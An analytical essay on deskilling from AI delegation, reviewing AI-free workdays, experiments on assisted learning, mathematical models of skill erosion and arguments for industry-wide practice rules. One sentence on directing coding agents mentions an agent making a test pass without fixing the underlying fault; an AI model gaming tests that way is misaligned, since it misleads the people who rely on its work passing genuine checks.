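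Goodall says this doesn't prove that doctors make better chief executives. Top hospitals may seek out doctors, or eminent doctors may prefer to work at top hospitals. The ranking makes the cause harder to identify, because part of each score comes from a survey of specialists, and a famous teaching hospital might both impress them and appoint a distinguished physician. Goodall replies that the best hospitals can choose from the widest range of candidates, so it is interesting that they so often choose doctors. That is a fair point, but their boards could be choosing doctors for their prestige.

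Even if doctors do run hospitals better, Goodall's finding would be about their past training. She counted anyone with a medical degree as a physician-leader. Most reported clinical experience, but she had no consistent figures for how long they had practised, and the study doesn't show whether any still saw patients. The advantage could come from medical knowledge that lasts for decades or from the respect that doctors on the staff give to another doctor, and neither would require the chief executive to keep practising.

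Neither Goodall nor Bandiera and colleagues measured the quality of goals or decisions. Sales and hospital scores depend partly on good decisions, but also on staff, money, reputation and luck. The studies also don't compare leaders who keep doing some of the work with equally experienced leaders who have stopped. A hospital group could make that comparison by following new medical directors, some of whom keep a weekly clinic while others give it up. Choosing at random who keeps a clinic would be better, because directors who choose to keep one may differ in other ways.

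### The cost in time and expertise

Short stints take little working time. If each of the four deliveries takes an hour, they use about 0.2% of a full-time working year. The employee who complained on Blind had total pay of $400,000, according to SFist, or about $200 an hour, so four deliveries would cost around $800 in pay. Half a day a month in a coffee shop takes about 2.5% of a chief executive's working time. The licensed nuclear staff who must work a minimum number of shifts each quarter spend far more time on them.

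Rotation disrupts the planning office more, because the office loses the person completely for a year or longer. It also interrupts specialised work that takes years to master. The Prussian general staff therefore kept a separate list of surveyors and other scientific specialists, who didn't rotate and gave up the prospect of command in the field. This exception seems sensible, though a specialist who never leaves the office may need another way to find out how people use the maps.

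Each move also creates a risk of mistakes while the newcomer learns the job. Moltke reduced this risk by making divisions so similar that commanders could move easily between them, and even specified how many spoons each division should have. A company whose departments all work differently can't copy the rotation as easily. Neither the German officers nor Corcoran count these mistakes, so it is unclear how common they were.

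Frequent moves can also defeat much of the purpose of putting managers in the field if the results of their decisions appear slowly. In the study of chief executives, the difference in productivity took about three years to emerge. Managers who change posts every year or two may therefore never see how their decisions turned out, and may be tempted to favour goals that look good quickly.

Leaders who keep practising their profession need to do it often enough to be safe. Skill in keyhole surgery can fade within months, so a hospital chief who operates only a few times a year to stay in touch with the work might put patients at risk. Seeing patients in a clinic alongside a colleague would be safer, and would probably teach the chief more about delays, staffing and paperwork than operating would.

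## Working days without AI

Someone who has handed a task to AI can practise it at their desk by switching the AI off, whereas DoorDash's office staff have to leave their desks to do the work they direct. By 2026 a few employers had begun to schedule time for work without AI, and some doctors wanted their profession to do the same.

The idea of working days without AI concerns both operators and goal-setters. A doctor who uses AI to spot growths during a procedure is an operator, while a programmer who tells AI agents what to build is increasingly a goal-setter. In the controlled experiments, researchers gave online volunteers fractions, reading questions or logic puzzles, and measured their unaided performance minutes after the AI help stopped. These experiments covered neither operators nor goal-setters, and they tested skill and effort but not judgment about goals.

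### Practices already in force

The website No AI Fridays describes the simplest version, for software teams. One day a week, programmers turn off their AI assistants, write code by hand and read the documentation themselves. They may still use AI tools that review code, because people can learn from comments on their own work. One of the site's reasons, which applies to anyone who delegates, is that people who hand over decisions stop noticing the trade-offs, and a day without the assistant gives them a chance to review its choices. The tone is half joking, though, and the site lists only one adopter, the open-source web tool htmx.

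*When Everyone Uses AI, Companies Risk Losing Critical Skills* (Goel, Martin and Kaffe, 2026), written by three Boston Consulting Group (BCG) employees, describes larger schemes. In one, an Indian bank holds an AI-free session on the first Friday of each month for all its business and support functions. Staff discuss case studies, do design assignments, review their team's recent work and hear briefings on the sector. These sessions may be useful, but much of their content isn't hands-on practice. For example, discussing a case study doesn't give a loan officer practice at assessing loan applications without AI.

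A US telecommunications company is introducing a yearly hackathon without AI, in which teams get three days to build a working prototype. This is much closer to the job, but a year is a long gap. If programming skill faded as fast as accuracy does in skills with a physical component, people who did no other work without AI would lose most of what they gained from one hackathon before the next.

Shell changes the order of work instead of banning AI for a day. Its junior staff must frame a problem, test their assumptions and produce a basic analysis by themselves before using AI to refine it. Other organisations run AI failure drills, which add false or unexpected AI answers to training exercises to see how employees respond. Like the planted engine faults in the adaptive automation experiments, these drills train employees to notice machine faults, not to work unaided. At CNIL, France's data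 protection authority, managers assess how well employees challenge what AI produces.

BCG reports that Shell's approach has led to better questions, clearer reasons for decisions and faster progress towards independent work, but it provides no comparison group. It gives no measurements for any of these schemes.

### How many executives see a problem

BCG also surveyed 70 senior executives in several industries. Half said they already saw skills eroding in their organisations, and more than 60% expected this to become a material threat within three to five years. Only one in ten companies had an organisation-wide strategy or targeted initiatives to deal with it, and a third had not explicitly discussed it.

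The sample was only 70 executives, so half means about 35 people and one in ten means about seven. BCG also sells advice on AI and on managing staff, so it gains if executives worry about the problem and have no plan. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a paper on how much human skill firms should keep in reserve, cites BCG's figures, as does a report by Kommersant's radio station in Russia (2026), so the figures in all three sources come from the same 70 executives.

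The executives reported their impressions rather than test results. Almost 90% associated the decline with staff relying on AI output without challenging it, and 53% with slower development of junior staff. They may be right, but both problems could occur in a firm where experienced people still perform as well without AI as they did before.

Asking the workers might not be much more reliable. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) points out that professionals may not know how far their skills have declined, because someone who keeps producing work with AI can feel they are still practising.

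The survey is more useful for showing which skills executives fear losing. They rated understanding and framing problems as most critical to performance, and judgment and decision-making as most at risk. People who set goals need these skills, but the experiments on unaided performance did not measure them.

### Advice and forecasts

Much of the writing about AI-free work is advice. *AI Play/Pause Days* is a team exercise from Atlassian, which sells workplace software and has its own AI tool. Teams of 3 to 15 people use AI as much as possible for one day, work without it for another, compare the two days and agree on one to three habits to keep. The exercise could show people where AI helps them, but one day without it is too little practice to maintain a skill.

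*Managing the Human Fallback* lists several stricter measures:

- settings where nobody uses AI
- a minimum number of cases that people must handle alone before they get access to it
- access in stages
- a rule that people commit to their own judgment before they see the AI's.

The evidence that employers use AI-free tests of skill is also mostly a forecast. According to Larridin, a software vendor, the research firm Gartner expects half of the world's organisations to require assessments of what candidates and employees can do without AI. Such tests would at least give managers information that AI-assisted work hides.

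Some remedies have little connection to the job. Kommersant reports that Dropbox, the file-storage company, is considering memory exercises, attention training and puzzles to protect staff from "cognitive atrophy". Practice usually transfers best to similar tasks, so an employee who gets better at puzzles may not get better at checking a contract.

Employers may also discourage AI use for reasons unrelated to skill. Kobie (2026), in *Our most prolific engineers*, reports that as Amazon's consumption of tokens (the units in which providers meter AI use) surged, the company told its software engineers in October 2026 that not every task needs AI. Engineers who follow this advice will probably stop using AI for small jobs they find easy and keep using it for difficult ones. To stay in practice, they would need to do some of the difficult jobs themselves.

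### What happens when the help stops

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each, one group practised with an AI assistant in a sidebar while a control group practised alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave both groups the same three problems. For the fraction problems, the assistant, GPT-5, had the solutions in advance, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Each experiment took about 13 to 15 minutes.

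The table shows how people did on the three final problems.

| Task | People analysed | Correct: after AI help | Correct: control group | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The differences in correct answers are 0.45, 0.20 and 0.42 standard deviations, all statistically significant. The differences in skipping are significant except in the second experiment.

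The first result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass this check by copying. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, the researchers tested everyone without help before the practice began, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six.

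Even the smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that people lost a skill. The control group had just worked through 11 fraction problems by themselves, while many people in the AI group had copied the answers, so missed practice may explain part of the gap. Effort may also explain some of it. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up, whereas an employee who gives up on a task usually has to explain why.

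In the second experiment, 61% of those who had the assistant said they mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 who had it but said they didn't use it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although both groups had practised alone. Differences between the people probably explain most of that gap, and could also explain why those who asked for hints did better than those who asked for answers.

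Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day or grows with months of use.

### Time spent thinking before asking

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, looked more closely at how people use help. They analysed 124 US graduates who solved puzzles by putting six objects in order using five logical rules. In a session of about an hour, participants worked alone for about eight minutes, then for 20 minutes with help available to some of them, then alone again. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right and revealed the position of one object per request.

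The researchers randomly varied how many points people lost for requesting help. One group had no help, one lost 0.1 points per request and one lost 0.18, when a solved puzzle earned one point. All groups tended to improve with practice. From the first phase to the last, the number of objects people placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without help, 1.66 in the 0.18-point group and 1.32 in the 0.1-point group. These results fit the idea that easy help slows learning, but they are weak evidence. The difference between the 0.1-point group and the group without help passed only a lenient statistical test. In the final phase, the groups were equally accurate, though the 0.1-point group was slower.

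Wu and colleagues then estimated how each person's underlying ability changed, using both accuracy and speed. They also calculated each person's "solo share", the average fraction of the time on a puzzle that the person spent working before first asking for help. Their estimates give

expected change in ability = 0.67 − 0.53 × starting ability + 0.13 × solo share,

where starting ability and solo share are relative to the average participant. People who started out weaker therefore gained more, and so did people who thought for longer before asking. One extra minute of independent work in the 20-minute phase went with about 1.5% higher accuracy and 2.5% faster answers later. The number of requests had no relationship to the change in ability once the researchers allowed for starting ability.

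Someone who asks for help often but late may therefore learn as much as someone who seldom asks. But Wu and colleagues didn't assign people to think for longer, so quick learning could have raised people's solo share, because quick learners would have needed help later or not at all. The estimate for solo share is also uncertain, with a plausible range from almost zero to 0.25. Of the 82 people who could ask for help, 33 never did, so any comparison of ways of using help includes only 49 people.

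The study also suggests that managers may misjudge people if they go by their assisted work. When the researchers used performance in the middle phase to predict performance in the last, they overestimated the people who had used help and underestimated those who hadn't.

### Feedback that discouraged people from taking whole answers

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how to change people's habits without taking the AI away. In August 2026 the researchers had 704 people in the UK practise ten fraction problems and then solve six without help. One of the five groups practised without AI. The other four had an assistant that gave guidance by default and a complete answer only when explicitly asked.

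Two of these four groups got feedback after each problem. An AI model described how the person had used the assistant, explained what that meant for their practice and suggested something to notice about their own understanding. It didn't tell them how much help to request. One group with feedback and one without had a points system, with no cash value, that rewarded people for doing more of the work themselves. A correct answer earned ten points if the person had asked for no more than guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result and one if they had asked for the whole answer.

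People who got feedback asked AI for the whole answer on about 12% of problems, compared with 16% for those who got none. They then solved about 66% of the test problems, compared with 60%. Their odds of asking for a complete answer were about half as high, and their odds of solving a test problem were about 1.5 times as high. Both results were significant in the planned one-sided tests but would narrowly miss the usual threshold in two-sided ones. People who had never had AI solved 65% of the test problems, about the same as those with feedback. The feedback may therefore have prevented a small loss, but people didn't learn more with AI than through ordinary practice.

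The reward made people less likely to ask for any kind of help, but it didn't significantly reduce requests for whole answers or improve the test results. People who had the assistant without feedback or rewards solved 62% of the test problems, not significantly fewer than the group without AI. Maier and colleagues suggest that this differs from Liu's result because their assistant didn't give answers unless asked. Fewer than 40% of the people who had only the assistant ever asked it for an answer.

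### Less AI, or more thinking with it

An employer can limit how much people use AI, as a day without AI does, or try to keep them reasoning while they use it, as Shell's rule for juniors does. The experiments somewhat favor the second approach, because what people handed over to AI predicted their later performance better than how much they used it. A limit on total use might also cut useful hints along with whole answers, as the reward in Maier's trial may have done.

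But people find it hard to keep reasoning when they can just ask for the answer. In Maier's trial, those who had just taken a whole answer did so again on the next problem 70% of the time without feedback and 56% of the time with it. On a day without AI, once everyone has switched it off, nobody has to resist asking. A manager can also easily check that people are keeping to it, whereas nobody can easily see whether a colleague thought about a problem before typing it into a chatbot.

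People can make their own reasoning visible by writing down a prediction before they run the AI. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a hospital's radiotherapy staff, who used an AI system called RadPlan to plan treatments. After about six months, they reported that their skills in manual planning and quality checking were slipping. One physicist started a weekly bet in which the team predicted RadPlan's output before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet takes a few minutes, requires people to reason about a real case and shows them at once how far off they were. It may also teach them how the AI behaves, which a day without it can't do. Nobody measured whether the bet preserved anyone's skill, and people who learn to predict the system may learn its mistakes too.

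### Protected practice in medicine

Doctors have discussed unaided practice more than most professions, largely because of a disputed Polish study. In that study, doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies done without AI before AI became routine, and in 22.4% afterwards. Sánchez (2026) reviewed research on AI and diagnosis in *Augmentation or erosion?* and found no other direct study of whether doctors lose skill after using AI. Sánchez suggests auditing how well doctors perform without AI, but says the idea still needs testing.

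*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* (Marchi and Corbetta, 2026) reports a survey of interventional pulmonologists, who examine and treat the lungs with instruments such as flexible scopes. Of the 150 invited in ten countries, 118 answered in May 2026. The table shows how many agreed with each countermeasure to deskilling.

| Countermeasure | Share who agreed |
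|---|---|
| Simulator training to maintain competence | 86% |
| Structured training sessions without AI | 84% |
| Monitoring performance over time after AI arrives | 78% |
| Formal rules, including a minimum number of procedures without AI | 70% |

These are opinions about a risk that most respondents had not yet faced, because AI was still uncommon in their field. Respondents rated each measure separately, and support for simulators and AI-free sessions differed by only two people, so the order of those two means little. The last question combined minimum numbers with formal rules in general, so support for a quota alone could be lower. 73% of respondents worried that routine use of AI would erode existing skills, and 83% that it would stop trainees from developing them.

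The FAA does not mandate minimum hours of manual flying, although Marchi and Corbetta say it does and cite aviation as a precedent for requiring specialists to perform a minimum number of unaided procedures. Such a quota would also be hard to justify because nobody knows how many a specialist needs.

Simulators also let doctors practise without putting patients at risk. In a randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found a precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. A doctor who switches it off to stay in practice may therefore miss a growth in a real patient.

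### Nobody seems to have tested it over months

No published trial appears to have tested scheduled AI-free periods among working professionals over months. The experiments with fractions, reading and puzzles lasted an hour or less, and none compared people who took regular breaks from AI with people who used it continuously.

Two longer studies cover related questions, but neither tests whether scheduled breaks from AI prevent a loss of skill. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52% to 96%. The researchers recommend alternating assisted and unassisted work but didn't test this. Each survey had between 21 and 36 participants, not always the same people, and there was no control group. *Process-Constituted Intelligence*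 (2026) cites a prospective trial by Pedersen and colleagues on learning and deskilling among doctors who use AI in colonoscopy.

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) calls the evidence on deskilling "nascent" and proposes estimating how earlier use of an algorithm changes the quality of the decisions people later make without it. A negative value would mean that people had lost skill, and a positive one that they had learned from using the algorithm. A before-and-after comparison can't isolate this effect, because people also gain experience, cases change and resources run short. For the same reasons, an employer that introduced AI-free Fridays and saw better work six months later couldn't be sure that the Fridays had caused the improvement.

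A useful trial would need at least three groups of teams: one with a weekly day without AI, one whose members write down their own answer before consulting it, and one that carries on as usual. Testing everyone without AI would show whether either practice preserves skill. The researchers should also test how well people direct AI, by planting errors in its work for them to find and having independent judges rate the goals they set, because a programmer who stays good at writing code might be no better at directing an agent that writes it.

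### What an unaided day teaches someone who directs agents

In *Stack Underflow*, an essay about software engineers who now manage coding agents, Malouf (2026) asks, "How can I manage what I'm forgetting how to do myself?" These engineers tell the agent what to build, judge the result and step in when the agent gets stuck. A day of writing code by hand plausibly helps with the last two, since both require reading and debugging code.

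Working without AI may also help people ask for the right thing. An engineer who builds a login page by hand, instead of telling an agent to do it, has to decide how many wrong passwords to allow, when to log people out and what to tell someone whose account is locked. An agent may settle all of this itself, so the engineer might never learn that there was a choice. After building one page by hand, the engineer can write a better request for the next. Toyota's welders learned something similar when they welded by hand before programming the robots.

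A day without AI teaches people much less about the agents. Someone writing code by hand gets no practice at reviewing 20,000 lines from an agent, dividing a project among several agents or noticing that one has made a test pass without fixing the fault. People need to practice these skills with the agents running, such as in failure drills or the radiotherapy team's bet.

The choice of task matters as much as the number of days. People who choose their own task will probably pick something small and familiar, much as many pilots turn off the autopilot but keep other automation on. They would learn more by diagnosing a fault that an agent had failed to fix, or by rebuilding one part of an agent's work and comparing the two versions.

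Many people who direct agents have never done the underlying work. A marketing director who has agents build a website won't become a programmer by working one day a week without AI, and probably doesn't need to. But they can usefully frame the problem unaided, by writing down what they want, how they would recognise success and what could go wrong before they open the AI. This is close to what Shell requires of its juniors, and it practises the skill that BCG's executives consider most important. People improve at it only if they find out whether they were right, so the director would need to keep the note and reread it when the results arrive, perhaps months later.

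Juniors need a different arrangement. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that people can, in principle, regain a lost skill simply by resuming the practice that AI displaced. That doesn't help juniors because, like Bainbridge's later generations of operators, they never acquired the skill. Allan (2026), in *The Ladder is Missing Rungs*, calls the software version of this problem the "supervision paradox". A junior who spends Fridays alone with problems they can't solve may learn little, so an employer that wants future supervisors would need to have an experienced colleague work through the problems with them.

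## What the practices cost and whether competitors can afford them

When an experienced colleague spends Fridays working through problems with juniors without AI, they all get less done on those days. Their employer has to judge whether the skill is worth the lost output, and a competitor may decide that it isn't. Both have little evidence to guide them, and most of it consists of mathematical models from 2026 that treat human ability as a single quantity. The most relevant field study counted employees' AI queries and sales but didn't measure their skill, knowledge or judgment.

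### A formula for the trade-off

For an organisation that keeps people in practice in case the machine fails, practice pays when

share of work done by hand × output lost on that work < chance of needing human skill × loss avoided by having it.

The last term is how much less damage the failure would do if a practised person handled it instead of an out-of-practice one. It is usually smaller than the total damage, because even a skilled person can't prevent all of it.

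Suppose a team using AI produces work worth $10 million a year and would produce half as much by hand. (All figures here are invented.) If the team works by hand 5% of the time, it loses 2.5% of its output, or $250,000 a year. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance each year of a failure that people have to handle, and that being in practice would save $4 million when it happens. The expected benefit is $400,000 a year, so the practice is worth its cost.

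Now suppose a better machine doubles the team's output and fails one-fifth as often. Suppose also that so much depends on it that being in practice saves twice as much as before each time the machine fails.

| | Current machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly output with the machine | $10 million | $20 million |
| Output lost while working by hand | 50% | 75% |
| Cost of working by hand 5% of the time | $250,000 | $750,000 |
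| Yearly chance of needing human skill | 10% | 2% |
| Loss avoided by being in practice | $4 million | $8 million |
| Expected benefit | $400,000 | $160,000 |

The practice now costs more than four times what it brings in. To break even, it would have to save $37.5 million per failure. A failure could plausibly cost a nuclear plant that much, but not most software teams.

Organisations usually know fairly well what these practices cost. Hand-flying uses a little extra fuel, for example, and the minimum shifts for nuclear licence holders take about a ninth of a full-time worker's hours each quarter. They mostly have to guess at the benefits, because serious failures are rare and nobody knows how much worse an unpractised person would have handled them.

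Better machines may also increase the amount of involvement people need. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, workers lose skill when they leave the work to a functioning AI, and they learn by staying involved with an AI that sometimes fails. To keep a worker's skill constant, a firm has to route this share of the work through them:

γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the chance that the AI fails, γ is the speed at which skill erodes and φ is the speed of learning. With the values the paper uses for one of its diagrams (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 60% if the AI fails 40% of the time and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. Yet as failures become rarer, the firm has less reason to pay for the skill. Scheduled drills could weaken this effect, since people would no longer have to wait for a failure to get practice.

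The formula values skill as a backup, which suits operators. But goal-setters use their judgment every time they give the machine an instruction, so the value of practice for them depends on how much it improves their goals. In the example, practice would break even if it made the team's output about 2.5% more valuable with the current machine, or about 4% with the better one. This threshold would never rise much above 5%, however productive the machine became, because a team that spends 5% of its time on practice can't lose more than 5% of its output. Nobody has measured whether doing some of the work improves people's goals, but if it does, this reason for practice would weaken far less than the need for a backup as machines improve.

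### When losing skill leads people to delegate more

An employer can't always control how much of the work people do by hand. People who lose skill have more reason to delegate, and the more they delegate, the more skill they lose. Several models from 2026 describe this loop. Most of their parameters are assumed, so their numbers are not forecasts.

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one person who faces a long series of similar tasks:

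change in skill = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

change in delegation = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − a)²]

Here θ is the person's skill and a is the AI's, both between 0 and 1. The variable p is the share of tasks the person delegates, Δ is the strength of skill decay, and κ is how quickly the person's habits change. In the first equation, skill grows when the person does tasks alone and fades when they delegate. In the second, the squared terms are the person's error and the AI's error, so the person delegates more whenever the AI currently does better. The person doesn't consider how delegating will affect their skill later.

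In the model, people end up either with full skill and no delegation or with no skill and full delegation. A boundary separates the starting points that lead to these two outcomes, so two people who start out almost alike can end up at opposite extremes. For someone exactly as skilled as the AI, the boundary is at p = (1 − a)/(1 − a + Δa), where p is the share of tasks they delegate at the start and a is the AI's skill. If Δ is 2, the default in the paper's diagrams, and a is 0.5, that person eventually loses all skill if they start by delegating more than a third of their tasks. If a is 0.9, the threshold falls to about 5%. Better AI also extends the period during which delegating appears to help.

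The tipping point disappears if an employer fixes the share of delegated work, p. Skill then settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), whatever its starting level. With one day in five without AI, skill settles at 0.11 if Δ is 2, but at 0.71 if Δ is 0.1. In the model, a weekly day without AI can therefore be nearly useless or quite effective, depending on Δ, which nobody has measured for real jobs. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate Δ from records of people's work, but demonstrate the method only on synthetic data.

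They also assume that a person who never uses AI eventually reaches perfect skill, and so overtakes any AI that is less than perfect. Under that assumption, delegation always leads to worse work in the end. If the AI is instead better than people could ever become, those who delegate everything still lose their skill, but the quality of the work doesn't suffer.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, add pressure from other people:

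change in capability = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

change in delegation = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄

H is human capability, D is the share of work delegated, K is the AI's capability and D̄ is the average delegation among everyone else. The other parameters are the speed of learning (α), the speed of forgetting (β), the response to the AI's advantage (γ), the strength of peer pressure (δ) and a small capacity to learn from nothing (ε). The model's three axioms are that learning requires some existing capability, that it requires practice, and that people forget what they don't use.

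In simulations by Park and colleagues, human capability stayed above 0.8 as long as the AI's was below 0.8. It dropped to 0.59 when the AI reached 0.85 and to 0.16 when the AI reached 0.90. With the AI at 0.90, compulsory practice without it one day in five raised human capability from 0.16 to 0.31. They correctly describe this as preserving 92% more capability, but it still leaves people below a third of the maximum. Capability passed 0.5, the level they treat as resilient, only when people worked without AI two days in five.

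They estimate that the weekly day reduces that day's output by about 20%, or the week's by 4%. With the better machine in the earlier example, which lets people produce four times what they can by hand, the same day would reduce the week's output by 15%. Their simulations also suggest that an AI that is unavailable a quarter of the time would leave people 2.7 times as capable as an AI that never fails would. Relying on outages would be an expensive way to train people, and a firm could schedule the same practice for quiet periods instead.

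The data behind this model are weak. Park and colleagues estimated the speed of forgetting in each of four fields from a single figure. For aviation, they treated a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of ability, assuming that nearly all the pilots could once have passed. They also fitted the model to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, which are at best indirect evidence about AI at work. They acknowledge that the threshold near 0.85 is a hypothesis derived from the model. Their comparison of test scores puts GPT-4 slightly above it in March 2023, so if they are right, AI crossed the threshold more than three years ago.

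Park and colleagues also warn that a society that delegated for a decade might need centuries to recover. This follows from their assumption that people with almost no skill learn extremely slowly. But every expert started with almost no skill, and most became experts within years.

### Which tasks to keep

Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, ask which tasks people should do themselves. In their November 2026 model, a worker has either low or high skill and faces tasks that are instructive, repetitive or novel. The table shows how many points a low-skilled worker earns on the two kinds of task that matter most for the result.

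| Task | Reward by hand | Reward with AI | Chance of becoming highly skilled, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructive | 10 | 15 | 30% |
| Repetitive | 9 | 14 | 5% |

Yang and colleagues calculate that low-skilled workers should generally do instructive tasks by hand and give repetitive ones to AI. In their calculation, workers have no chance of improving when they hand either kind of task to AI. The benefit of high skill comes from novel tasks, which earn a skilled person 100 points and AI 1. A reward in the next period counts for 90% of the same reward now.

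Doing either task by hand loses 5 points now. For an instructive task, this is worthwhile if the long-run value of high skill exceeds that of low skill by at least 5/(0.9 × 0.3), or about 18.5 points. For a repetitive task, the gap would have to be at least 5/(0.9 × 0.05), or about 111 points. An employer who accepts this reasoning would choose practice tasks by how much they teach rather than set a day for doing everything by hand.

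All the points and probabilities are illustrative, and the result depends on AI being nearly useless for novel tasks. Yet Yang and colleagues mention AI agents that quickly solve mathematical conjectures, which is not repetitive work. If AI earned 90 points on novel tasks instead of 1, high skill would be worth far less, and handing over even the instructive tasks could be the better choice.

A second version of the model covers a whole firm, where senior staff using AI produce all the output and have a 7% chance of leaving each period. The best policy is to hire juniors as a reserve and keep them off AI, because they then become ready for promotion slightly sooner. But this restriction doesn't reduce the firm's output in the model, since juniors produce nothing while seniors are using AI. In the model, the firm also can't hire trained seniors from elsewhere. A real firm that could recruit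 them from competitors would have less reason to train its own.

### Letting the AI assign the practice

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests letting the AI systems that assign work choose which tasks people do to maintain their skills. The paper, from Google DeepMind, describes how AI agents could divide up a goal, assign the parts to other agents or to people, and check the results. It proposes that such a system "should perhaps occasionally introduce minor inefficiencies" by giving people tasks that it would otherwise have assigned elsewhere. The aim is to avoid a future in which people can delegate work but can't judge the outcome, so the proposal covers people who set goals as well as operators.

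The system would track each junior's progress and assign tasks at the edge of their ability. AI would provide templates at first and withdraw them as the junior improved. Proximal State Nudging does something similar for learner drivers, but within a single lap rather than over months or years of work.

The proposal's main attraction is that a system could assign instructive practice, whereas people tend to choose something easy for themselves. Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that matter for delegation, including how serious a failure would be and whether anyone could undo it. A system could use these features to avoid assigning dangerous cases as practice.

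However, they have not tested the idea or estimated how many inefficient assignments would be enough. The system would also need to know how skilled each person is without help, which it can't learn from their assisted work. Customers would be worse off if their cases went to someone slower or less accurate than the AI. Staff might also resent getting tasks from a system that could do them better itself, and Tomašev and colleagues cite research linking the software that manages ride-hailing and delivery workers to stress and worse jobs.

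### Why a competitor might skip practice

A firm that drops practice saves money immediately, and any resulting loss comes years later. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, find that a decision-maker who fully foresees the loss of skill may still adopt AI for the immediate gain in productivity. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) applies their model to a manager with a three-year horizon, who discounts the future at 33% a year, and compares that rate with 10% for a worker. At those rates, a loss of $100,000 five years from now is equivalent to losing about $19,000 today for the manager and $61,000 for the worker.

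The loss could easily take longer than three years to appear. According to Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026), today's gains from AI come mainly from experts who developed their judgment before AI existed, while firms are hiring fewer of the juniors who would replace them. By the time those experts retire, the managers who saved the money may already have left.

Delayed harm alone does not create a competitive problem, though. If a firm bears all the harm from its own lack of skill, competitors that kept practising should eventually overtake it, and owners willing to wait have good reason to fund practice. Competition discourages practice more when part of the benefit goes to someone else. A bank that trains its loan officers may lose them to a bank that doesn't. When a hospital skips practice, its patients may bear the harm. A firm with thin profits may also go bankrupt before its investment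 in skill pays off.

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) model a similar problem, in which firms automate too much even though they know it will hurt them all, because each firm's layoffs reduce the spending that every firm depends on. More competition and better AI make this worse, and of the remedies they consider, only a tax on automation corrects it. They study the loss of customers rather than skill, so the comparison holds only to the extent that lost skill also harms other firms or the public.

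A firm that stops practice may find it hard to resume later. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, models people who copy their more successful peers. In this model, a temporary advantage, such as a period of low AI prices, can leave a whole population dependent on AI after the advantage has gone, because people have lost the skill they would need to switch back.

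A firm can also easily cut practice that it adopted voluntarily, since nobody outside the firm requires it and the savings are immediate. DoorDash's pause in deliveries and the hospitals that gave up executive rounds may be examples, though competition may not have been the reason in either case. There seem to be no figures on which programmes firms cut first when money is short.

### Industry-wide rules or each firm's choice

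A rule for the whole industry removes the advantage of skipping practice. For example, no US nuclear plant can undercut the others by giving its licensed staff fewer than the minimum number of shifts. Tomašev and colleagues make the same argument for "safety floors" that nobody can bypass for the sake of efficiency, because AI agents that compete on price and speed may otherwise skip expensive safety checks. They mean checks on financial transactions and health data, but the reasoning also applies to practice.

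Regulators would struggle to decide what a practice rule should require, because nobody has validated a quota even for hand-flying, and there is even less evidence for most office work. A rule may also keep people practising a task that no longer matters. And it binds only the firms in one jurisdiction, which matters little for power stations but a lot for software companies with foreign competitors. Rules therefore make most sense where failures hurt outsiders and firms can't easily move their work abroad. Elsewhere, firms probably know better than a regulator which skills they need.

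A regulator could require a result instead of a number of hours. Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose periodic "AI-off" assessments and a simple measure of drift:

drift = change in unaided performance / time between assessments.

If drift is zero or positive, people are keeping their skill, whatever the method. Firms could then look for the cheapest method that works. They could also coach staff for the test, as the Michigan pipeline company's routine drills did unintentionally, so the assessments would need to include unfamiliar cases. Like most tests, the assessments would measure how well people do the task, not whether they choose good goals.

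No rule would be necessary if practice paid for itself. Toyota's manual lines may have done so, although it's unclear how much of the saving came from working by hand. *Managing the Human Fallback* adds that practice may help a firm recruit. When the paper's two competing firms pay the same wages, workers prefer the one where they will build more valuable skills. Competition may lead a firm to give workers more hands-on work if they care enough about this, but it leads the firm to give them less if they don't care much, because skilled people can leave.

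Recruitment is a sensible counter-argument, but it favours people who are already good. It gives firms a reason to invest in workers whose skill is close to the AI's, whereas the need for a backup is a reason to invest in the weakest. A firm that offers practice mainly to attract talent might therefore neglect the juniors who need it most.

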